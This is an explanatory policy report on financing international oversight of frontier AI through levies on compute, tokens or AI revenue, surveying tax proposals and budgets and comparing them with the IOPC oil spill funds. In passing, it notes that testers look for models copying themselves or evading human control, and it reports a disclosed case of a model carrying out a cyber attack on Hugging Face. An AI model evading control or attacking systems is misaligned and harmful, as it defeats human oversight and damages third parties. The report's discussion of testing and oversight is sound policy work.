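# Levies on AI compute and frontier AI revenue to finance international oversight

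## What is an AI levy, and what oversight would it pay for?

An AI levy is a compulsory charge on some measurable part of the artificial intelligence business, such as the sale of specialised chips, the hours those chips run, or the revenue of the companies that train the largest models. This report considers one use of the proceeds, which is to fund an international agency that would test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and check whether states and companies keep any agreements they make about them. No such agency exists. Small national institutes, funded by general taxes, do most of the public testing of frontier models today.

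In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons for taxing AI: to put a price on harmful activity, to redistribute unevenly shared gains and costs, and to fund regulators. They argue that AI rules depend on monitoring, auditing and technical expertise, which are hard to fund. Their argument concerns national taxes, chiefly in the United States. The same economic reasoning applies to an international levy, but setting one up would take much more diplomacy.

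### Where a levy could attach

A handful of firms design and manufacture AI chips. Cloud providers and other data-centre operators buy thousands of these chips, connect them into clusters and rent out computing time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use this computing power, or "compute", to train models and then to run them when users send requests. They charge customers by subscription or by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Other companies, known as deployers, build products on a developer's model and sell them to the public. A government could therefore charge the chip maker per chip, the cloud provider per chip-hour, the developer per token or on its revenue, or the final customer on the purchase. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own models, so part of its compute is never sold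 at a market price.

Compute has attracted attention as a collection point because it is physical, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters draw a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply a particular buyer, and an inspector can count chips and the operations they perform. A few companies also dominate key steps in chip production. The paper is about regulation, but a visible base and a small number of payers also make a tax easier to collect.

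Measuring how much compute was used does not show what it was used for. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce search engine results is AI-related, since those results indirectly produce data for training models. Sastry and colleagues write that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models, and that small-scale systems for military use could carry major risks. A compute levy would raise almost nothing from these systems.

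### What the money would buy

The closest existing example of such oversight is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading AI systems before and after release. They study how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. They also look for signs that a model could copy itself without permission or evade human control.

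This work takes more labour as models turn into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake while booking the right flight, so testers have to review every step.

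People who can do this work are expensive to hire. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint reports that many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join. An international agency could not count on people accepting pay cuts everywhere it recruited.

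Evaluators also need secure computers to run the models and their own experiments. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded compute, which it lists separately from its annual funding. An agency without a host government's supercomputers would have to rent or borrow the equivalent, and the obvious lenders are the companies it examines. Britain already has an example of such help, though for a research laboratory rather than a regulator. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

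Inspection means checking whether a developer's account of its work is true, which is a separate job from evaluating what a model can do. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls this field AI verification and describes it as checking claims about how companies have developed, tested and assessed their systems. Under an international agreement, inspectors might also visit data centres to confirm what the chips there were being used for. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan, the British AI minister, offers a precedent for starting small, recalling that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

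A levy could also pay for investigating accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyber attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An investigator would need access to the developer's records and the skill to reconstruct what the system did. Britain's Cabinet Office is working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how companies might report near misses. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

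How much oversight an agency can afford may determine how much authority it has. A bill introduced in the US Congress in November 2026 would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that reviewers would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and that a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline. Under a rule like that, a shortage of staff could allow a model to be released before its review was finished.

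### What governments spend now

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded body of its kind, according to Mint. It received £240 million in the government's 2025 settlement, a figure that also appears in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

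The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the new £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times the American figure, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six in July, and the Associated Press put it at about eight in November. Together, the two budgets total roughly $99 million a year.

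Congress may close the gap. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the American centre in law provided $20 million a year when a House committee approved it in June 2026. Obernolte thought the centre needed closer to $100 million and proposed that sum in an amendment, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre would require. By late November, an AI bill he co-wrote contained $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The bill's Republican backers hoped to pass it before 3 January 2027, when a Democratic majority takes over the House.

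These sums give only a sense of scale. Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. Mint notes that the British institute has no policing power and depends on voluntary relationships with the laboratories, and Transformer makes the same point about the American one. An agency required to inspect sites in many countries would have costs that neither institute has now.

The American case also shows why people look for money outside government budgets. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials, describes three overlapping budgets: officials were reviewing the spending plan for fiscal 2026 while Congress worked on 2027 and NIST prepared its request for 2028. *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (Government Executive, 2026) reported that the president's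 proposal for 2027 would cut NIST, although it would raise spending on AI and Congress was likely to rewrite much of it.

An international agency would face this problem many times over. Its usual income would be member states' dues and voluntary contributions, which both depend on decisions that national politicians make again and again, often every year. The British settlement shows that a government can choose to commit itself for longer, but a later government may not want to keep that commitment.

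### The parts of a levy

Anyone designing a levy has to decide what it applies to, who pays it and where the money goes, but has little control over who ultimately bears the cost.

The *levy base* is the quantity on which the government calculates the charge: chips sold, chip-hours, tokens or revenue. The rate may be a percentage of a value, such as one per cent of a developer's revenue, or a fixed amount per unit, such as one cent per chip-hour.

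The *remitter* is the party that hands over the money, and it need not be the party that is legally liable. Faivre and Cen give the example of sales tax, which the purchaser legally owes but the shop passes on to the government. Similarly, a cloud provider could collect a levy from the developers who rent its chips. Governments like large remitters with good accounts because a few hundred companies are easier to audit than millions of customers.

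*Incidence* is how the real cost of a levy is divided after prices adjust. Suppose a government charges a cloud provider $1 for each unit of computing it sells, and the provider raises its price by 60 cents. The provider remits the whole dollar, but its customer bears 60 cents of it (leaving aside any lost sales). The customer may then raise its own prices. No statute can fix this division, because it depends on how easily each party can buy or sell elsewhere.

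*Earmarking* means reserving the proceeds for one purpose. American fuel taxes, for example, go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. Faivre and Cen warn that without an earmark, legislators can spend the revenue on something unrelated. If AI companies pay a levy into a national treasury and parliament votes each year on how much to send to an international oversight agency, the agency gains very little over ordinary dues. But earmarking also makes it harder to redirect the money as needs change.

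### Fixed rates and apportioned costs

A *fixed-rate levy* sets the rate in advance, so the revenue varies with the base. Under a *cost-apportioned levy*, the agency's governing body first approves a budget, and the payers then divide it in proportion to their shares of the base. If the budget is C, the total base is B and one payer's part of the base is b, that payer owes C × b/B.

A 1% levy on a hypothetical $10 billion in revenue would fund a budget of $100 million, about what the British and American institutes now receive together in a year.

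| | Base of $10 billion | Base doubles to $20 billion | Base halves to $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1%: agency receives | $100 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Apportioned budget: agency receives | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Apportioned budget: resulting rate | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Under a fixed rate, the agency's income rises in a boom and falls in a slump, whether or not its workload has changed. Under apportionment, its income stays steady and the rate changes instead.

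The two designs also affect individual payers differently. Suppose three developers share the $10 billion base, with revenues of $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. Under either design, they initially pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the largest developer doubles its revenue while the others' revenues stay the same, its bill rises to $100 million under a 1% rate and the other bills don't change. Under an apportioned budget, its bill rises to only about $67 million, and the other two bills fall to $20 million and about $13 million. If the largest developer instead moves beyond the levy's reach, a fixed rate leaves the agency with half its income. Apportionment preserves the full budget but doubles what the two remaining companies pay, which gives them a strong interest in making sure no developer escapes the levy.

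Under apportionment, the agency's budget still needs political approval, but the debate takes place in its governing body instead of in national parliaments. A fixed rate avoids that yearly debate until someone wants to change the rate.

### Taxes, fees and treaty contributions

The word "levy" is imprecise, and a levy's legal form affects who must consent to it. The OECD, as quoted by Faivre and Cen, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority". "Unrequited" means that the payer gets nothing specific in return. A charge on AI revenue that funded general oversight would fit this definition even if the money went directly to an international body.

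A fee pays for a service. An agency might charge a developer $2 million for each model it evaluates. Companies tend to accept fees more readily than taxes because they can see what they are buying. But such a fee raises nothing from a developer that submits no models, and it is a poor way to finance accident investigation or basic research, because no single company orders them.

A treaty contribution is based on an agreement between states. Usually the state owes the money and may raise it however it likes, from general taxation or from its AI companies. A treaty can also name companies as the payers and require each member state to make them pay.

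A levy's form can determine whether it passes. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax legislation by simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids the larger majority that most contested bills need in the Senate. Ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The United States might therefore be able to enact a charge on its own AI companies but be unable to join a treaty that imposed the same charge.

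## Who has proposed charging AI companies, and for what purpose?

Most people who want to charge AI companies want to spend the money in their own country, usually on workers who lose their jobs to AI. A smaller group wants to fund international causes, such as climate finance or help for countries that lack computers and technical skills. Hardly anyone has proposed charging AI companies to pay for international oversight of AI, and no government is known to have endorsed the idea as of December 2026.

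The longest list of options is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) by Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. It groups the measures by who would pay. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate, while the other five are general reforms such as a wealth tax. The list includes taxes on chips, tokens and AI revenue, but all 34 measures are for US city, state or federal governments.

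Ramzanali's figures help explain why so many people are looking for a new tax. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government would lose money if companies replaced workers with AI. The corporate income tax could not easily fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that payroll taxes will bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. They would still owe a charge on tokens or revenue.

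### National taxes to replace lost wages

Bill Gates proposed taxing robots in 2017, according to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), a critique from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. His supporters argued that robots would displace workers and shrink the tax base. In August 2026, Gates suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

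In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a token tax that would give the government 3% of the revenue a language model earned, for redistribution. The Decoder quoted him as saying, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." Despite its name, this is a levy on revenue. At 3%, developers with combined annual revenue of about $3.3 billion would pay $100 million a year, roughly what the British and American testing institutes now receive together.

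Other token taxes would charge a fixed amount per unit. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a fraction of a cent for each unit of data that large AI companies process. The proceeds would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Bloomberg Government notes that he never specified the fraction. Its size matters because even a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to the price of a million tokens, far more than developers usually charge for them. A percentage is easier to judge, and Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, compares this surcharge to the payroll taxes that employers already pay.

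In Congress, Representative Greg Casar's bill ties the rate of a token tax to the unemployment rate. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a trust fund that would pay for jobs in childcare, education, construction and other fields. A rate that rises with unemployment suits that purpose because it provides money when people need work. It would suit an oversight agency badly, because unemployment could stay low in a year when developers released many dangerous models, leaving the agency little money to test them.

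Some lawmakers would rather tax data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with a capacity above one megawatt, and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. She would spend the money on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure. A draft from Senator Ron Wyden would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators. He asked the public how to spend the proceeds, and said that helping people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority. Salinas's tax would raise more than seventeen times the combined budgets of the two testing institutes if her estimate is right, so a small share of the revenue could greatly expand public testing. According to Leddy's account, neither she nor Wyden proposed spending the money on testing.

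The largest published revenue estimate comes from Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, relaying a New York Post report, describes a 35% tax that would raise up to $600 billion by 2030. It is unclear whether this is one year's revenue or a cumulative total. Either way, a 35% tax would need about $1.7 trillion in taxed AI spending to raise $600 billion. Bridgewater would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. Critics cited in *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) doubt that governments can meter AI use for tax purposes and question whether the share purchases would amount to public support for the industry.

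Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI* traces his plan to an article by two law professors. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each liable company issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or AI services. To count as a provider of AI services, a company would have to develop or sell a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable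 in equity* gives the deadline for this as 90 days.

Sanders's plan would also give the public some control over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose company directors, with public safety among its goals. This is a form of oversight through ownership, but the commission would answer only to the United States. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns a stake in them. Paying salaries from such a fund could also be difficult. The bill authorises annual spending of 5% of the fund's market value but does not allow distributions that require selling the shares, so if the companies paid no dividends, the fund could have very little cash even if its shares were very valuable.

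Two other ideas are too vague to call taxes yet. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to contribute to an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers. He told Bloomberg that a tax was possible but would not describe the alternatives or name an amount. On 6 July 2026 President Trump said that AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country" but declined to explain what form it might take, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*.

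| Proposer and date | Charge, with any claimed yield | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | 3% of revenue from model use | Suggestion in an interview | The Decoder |
| Kelly, by May 2026 | Company contributions, with no amount or mechanism | Outline | Bloomberg Government |
| Steyer, by May 2026 | Unspecified fraction of a cent per token | Campaign proposal | Bloomberg Government |
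| Sanders, June 2026 | Half of each company's shares | Senate bill, S. 4825 | Leddy |
| Trump, July 2026 | "Contribution", with no amount or mechanism | Spoken remarks | Chow |
| Casar, August 2026 | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | House bill, H.R. 10044 | Leddy |
| Wyden, August 2026 | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Draft for public comment | Leddy |
| Salinas, August 2026 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour; $1.76 billion a year | House bill, H.R. 10102 | Leddy |
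| Bridgewater, reported October 2026 | 35% of AI use; up to $600 billion by 2030 | Paper and informal talks with policymakers | Hedgeweek |

The three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the Republican president could still veto them.

### What AI companies say about being taxed

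Several AI companies and their leaders say they would accept higher taxes under some conditions. Anthropic's conditions are the most explicit. Its June 2026 plan has three tiers, which Fortune (2026) describes as unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. American unemployment was 4.3% when the plan came out, below the first tier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says governments would need new sources of tax revenue at the third tier, and lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing company equity as ways to distribute it. According to The Decoder's account of the plan, the company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits.

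Amodei's essay that month was less specific than his interview a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, which investors pay when they sell assets at a profit. The choice matters to Anthropic because a tax on AI companies would fall on it and its rivals, while a higher capital gains tax would fall on investors in every industry.

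OpenAI's April 2026 proposals include a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour and returns from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Bloomberg Government adds that OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. A higher corporate income tax would cost OpenAI nothing until it made a taxable profit. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has called for the federal government to send out generous income cheques. Jensen Huang, the founder of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has said he is open to tax ideas as a way to contribute to society, according to Mint's *'AI will change the world,' but could also create a devastating bubble*.

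Sanders quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk in his bill's findings as evidence that industry leaders support an AI wealth fund. In the quotations, none of them accepts his method, which would take half of each company. Axios says the leaders are making their offers because they know that anger about extreme wealth could quickly turn dangerous. They offer to pay for income support or a share in AI's profits. Anthropic's June plan also calls for government power to "block or deter" some AI releases, but the company ties its request for new tax revenue to unemployment.

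### Charges for international purposes

Some proposals need international cooperation but would still fund national budgets. Ben Ansell, an Oxford professor, suggested a token tax in a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, to capture some of the value created by AI models as the British population ages and other revenue comes under strain. He thinks the tax would probably require international agreement, and The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) gives two reasons. British firms would otherwise pay a tax on AI services that their foreign rivals avoided, and Britain would have to ask American and Chinese developers to let it audit their token counts continuously. An international oversight levy would face both difficulties too.

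The Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects, proposes a progressive tax on corporate profits worldwide, under which the most profitable companies would pay the highest rates. Its *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests building on the international minimum tax negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The tax is meant to protect governments from losing revenue as income moves from workers to capital. Countries would coordinate their rates, but the plan would not necessarily give an international body any money.

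In March 2026, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, proposed charging every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, a share of its revenue. The money would go into a central European fund for new cultural works. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that developers would in return be protected from liability for training on material that is freely accessible online. Mensch offered the plan as a starting point and did not specify a rate. Creators have reason to object, since the fund would not pay the individuals whose work trained the models. Shortly before his proposal, the European Parliament had also rejected the idea of a flat-rate payment in exchange for a global training licence.

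The levy would still raise money across borders for a fixed purpose. It would charge companies based on where they sell their services, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement, has suggested a broader AI levy to help pay for climate finance.

In 2020, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a binding commitment by an AI company to give away part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The main reason to ask for the commitment early is that it costs the company little to make while such profits seem unlikely.

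The obligation would depend on profits as a share of world economic output. If that output were $100 trillion and a clause took 10% of any profit above 1% of it, a company with $1.5 trillion in profit would owe $50 billion, which is 10% of the $500 billion above the threshold. The researchers meant the money to benefit humanity broadly, and a company could name an oversight agency as one recipient. But the agency would receive nothing until a developer became more profitable than any company today, and it would need to start testing models long before then.

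### The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

The United Nations has gone furthest in linking money from technology companies to an international AI fund. In 2024 member states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", and an advisory body recommended a global fund for countries falling behind in AI. The Secretary-General's response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), considers a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would help the least prepared countries acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national AI strategy over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

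Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money. The report also suggests that a consortium of large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", but does not define which transactions are relevant. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher one.

The report cites as precedents national funds that extend telephone service and the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid since 2006. These examples weaken the case for a voluntary scheme, because telephone companies generally have to pay into the national funds and passengers cannot opt out of the ticket charge where a government has adopted it. A platform could leave the AI consortium at any time. A development fund might survive the loss of a donor, but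 an inspector that depended on donations would have to worry about offending the companies it inspected.

The report also suggests that exchanges that trade digital assets could make small voluntary contributions, and that creditors could cancel a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. Another of its ideas is AI development bonds, which would let a fund borrow against donors' long-term pledges and spend the money immediately, as vaccine bonds already do. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also recommends such bonds, for AI research and development in countries outside the rich West. Bonds have to be repaid, so an oversight agency would still need money from a levy or member states.

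Among other things, the Global Fund would help legislators and regulators learn enough to write sensible rules, and help their countries take part in international negotiations. It would not carry out inspections. The report allows for closing the fund once it has met its goals, whereas an inspectorate would need money for as long as developers kept building powerful models.

### Who has proposed paying for oversight?

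Faivre and Cen come closest to proposing a tax for international oversight. They include funding regulators among their reasons for taxing AI, but they are writing about national regulators. Bridgewater also proposes both a tax and stricter supervision, but it would use the tax revenue to buy shares for citizens. Jensen, its chief investment officer, would give extra scrutiny to companies that control more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity, and the firm wants government officials to interview laboratory staff regularly about risks.

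Proposals for international AI agencies have focused on the agencies' powers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The AI agency would monitor and harmonise national rules based on compute. These rules might require data centres to report how customers use them. The same reports could be used to calculate what each company owed under a levy on compute, although Belfield proposes them for regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other designs, including a coordinated pause by developers and a multinational consortium to build advanced AI.

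No prominent design appears to make a charge on compute or AI revenue the agency's main source of income, though some draft treaty or working paper may do so. Auctioning compute permits would also raise money, but its main purpose would be to limit how much AI developers could train. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes using private donations to start a temporary body. Donors could act before governments agreed on a treaty, but a permanent inspectorate funded this way would depend on their continued interest.

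In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporting such a body does not commit them to a levy, since they could pay for it through ordinary dues.

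## How do oil receivers finance the oil spill compensation funds?

Governments have made oil companies finance an international body through a levy since 1978, though no government has agreed to charge AI companies for one. The levy funds the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), two intergovernmental bodies that share a secretariat of 26 staff in London. The IOPC Funds directly invoice companies that receive oil by sea, and the money usually does not pass through national treasuries. It compensates people for damage from tanker spills and does not pay for ship inspections.

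The larger body, the 1992 Fund, is named after the year of its treaty and has 123 member states. Thirty-four of them also belong to the Supplementary Fund, which pays when a spill's cost exceeds the 1992 Fund's limit. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), compensation since 1978 totals £823 million, including £331 million related to a predecessor created by a 1971 treaty.

### Who pays after a spill

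The tanker's owner pays first. Under the rules in the IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2025), owners are liable regardless of fault and must carry insurance, but they can normally limit their liability to a sum based on the ship's size. The 1992 Fund covers damage above that sum with money from oil receivers.

A small tanker can do more damage than its owner has to pay for. When the Terranova sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, the treaty limited its owner's liability to 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth slightly more than a pound. By the end of 2025, people in the affected towns had filed 41,516 claims. The owner had also joined a voluntary industry agreement to reimburse the 1992 Fund up to a total of SDR 20 million, but the secretariat expects the claims to exceed that too.

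If a ship has no insurance, oil receivers can end up paying all the compensation. The barge Gulfstream, which spilled fuel oil off Tobago in February 2024, had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who really owned it. The 1992 Fund, which oil receivers finance, had paid about £4.9 million in compensation by the end of 2025.

### How the Funds set and collect the levy

A company becomes a contributor if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one calendar year. According to IOPC Funds (2025), oil counts when it enters a tank on shore straight after a sea voyage, wherever the ship loaded it. Oil from an offshore rig in the same country counts. Oil held on shore for loading onto another ship also counts, so the same oil can count twice. A transfer between two ships at sea does not count. State-owned companies pay on the same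 terms as private ones.

Every year, each member state sends the secretariat the name and address of every contributor and the tonnage of oil it received. National law must require companies to supply this information. The Parliament of Grenada's *Oil Pollution Damage Compensation Fund International Convention Act* (2021), for example, requires receivers to report to the finance ministry by 1 March and to pay what they owe the Fund. Since 2025, the secretariat has compared the reported figures with data from a commercial supplier of trade statistics and asked governments to explain large differences, according to the IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025).

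Each autumn the 1992 Fund's Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, decides how much to raise. A General Fund pays for administration and for the first SDR 4 million of each spill. If a spill costs more, the Assembly opens a separate Major Claims Fund for it. For each of these, the secretariat divides the sum needed by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne. It sends invoices in November, and companies must pay by 1 March.

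The apportionment formula from earlier, C × b/B, applies to each account separately. General Fund levies are based on the previous year's tonnage, while Major Claims Fund levies are based on tonnage from the year before the spill. So a company cannot reduce its share of a Major Claims Fund levy by importing less oil after the spill.

Suppose a refining company received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years. These are the charges on its invoice due by 1 March 2026, at the rates the secretariat published:

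| Account | Total to raise | Year of oil receipts | Rate per tonne | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8 million | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail (Rotterdam, 2018) | £6.5 million | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress (Philippines, 2023) | £5 million | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour (Singapore, 2024) | £15 million | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
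| Total | £34.5 million | | £0.0236073 | £236,073 |

For the General Fund, the secretariat divided £8 million by 1,445,223,684 tonnes of oil. The company received about 0.69% of that oil, so it pays the same share of the £8 million. Its whole invoice comes to 2.4 pence a tonne. If oil cost $70 a barrel, a tonne would cost roughly $500, and the levy would add less than 0.01% to the price.

The amount oil receivers owe varies widely from year to year. Levies due in March 2025 came to £63 million, nearly twice the total for March 2026. After the Prestige disaster off Spain in 2002, the Assembly raised £75 million for that spill in a single levy of 5.5 pence a tonne. In four of the years since 1996, it raised nothing for the General Fund.

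### What the money buys

In 2025 the 1992 Fund spent £36.8 million on claims, according to its unaudited accounts. Of this, £34.2 million went to claimants and the rest to handling the claims. Administration cost another £5.5 million. The whole secretariat costs about one-twelfth of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives in a year.

The 1992 Fund has levied about £780 million since 1996, including the sums due in March 2026, and has returned about £104 million. Once it has settled every claim from a spill, it returns whatever remains in that spill's Major Claims Fund, with interest, to the companies that paid. For example, contributors paid £118 million after the Erika spill of 1999 and later got £51.2 million back. The 1992 Fund keeps a reserve of £19 million, more than three times its administrative budget for 2026, so it can begin paying claims before the next round of invoices.

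The Supplementary Fund costs its members very little because no spill has been large enough to need it. It has raised money only twice, collecting £1.4 million in 2006 and £1.5 million in 2017 for running costs. Each member state must pay as if it had received at least a million tonnes of oil, even if it has few or no oil importers, and its government covers any shortfall. An AI levy could use a similar minimum to collect money from countries that have no large AI companies.

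### Which countries' companies pay most

Member states reported 1.43 billion tonnes of oil for 2024. India accounted for 17%, Japan and South Korea for about 10% each, Italy for 7% and the Netherlands for 6%, so companies in these five countries pay about half of a levy based on that year's tonnage. In 2025 the secretariat invoiced 261 contributors for just over £62 million, an average of about £240,000.

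These companies mostly pay for damage in other countries. The Philippines received about 0.5% of the oil in 2024, but the 1992 Fund has paid £25.4 million in compensation for the Princess Empress spill there. The countries that receive the most oil do get extra influence. An Executive Committee of 15 states decides on difficult claims, according to the IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026), and seven of its seats go to states among the 11 largest receivers.

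A levy based on market share can fall very heavily on one country. The Supplementary Fund's treaty therefore limited any one state's companies to 20% of annual contributions. In 2006, the first year the Fund raised money, Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil. Japanese companies would have owed about £443,000 of the £1.4 million levy, but the cap reduced this to £280,000. Companies in other countries paid 17% more per tonne to make up the difference. The cap expired in 2010, when the oil reported by all members passed a billion tonnes. Article 36 ter of the 1992 Fund's treaty also contained capping provisions (IOPC Funds, 2020).

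American companies would probably owe a large part of any AI levy, and capping their share might help persuade the United States to join. But the companies that had to cover the shortfall would be fewer and smaller than the oil receivers that covered it when Japan's share was capped.

### States that do not report

Companies nearly always pay once they have an invoice. By November 2025, the 1992 Fund had collected 99.58% of all contributions it had ever levied. The Fund has more trouble getting the information it needs for the invoices. On 1 October 2025, five months after the deadline, 29 of the 124 states and territories that had to report had not finished their reports for 2024. The Dominican Republic had never sent a report in 26 years of membership, and Syria had sent none in 16.

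Most of the missing reports concern little or no oil. The secretariat estimated that it already had figures for 97% of the expected tonnage, and it expected 17 of the late reporters to declare no oil. Iran was an exception, having reported 16 million tonnes for the year before. Under apportionment, companies in other countries make up for any missing tonnage, so leaving out Iran's 16 million tonnes would raise their General Fund rate by about 1%. That increase may be too small for anyone to object to strongly, but the omission still rewards the government that fails to report.

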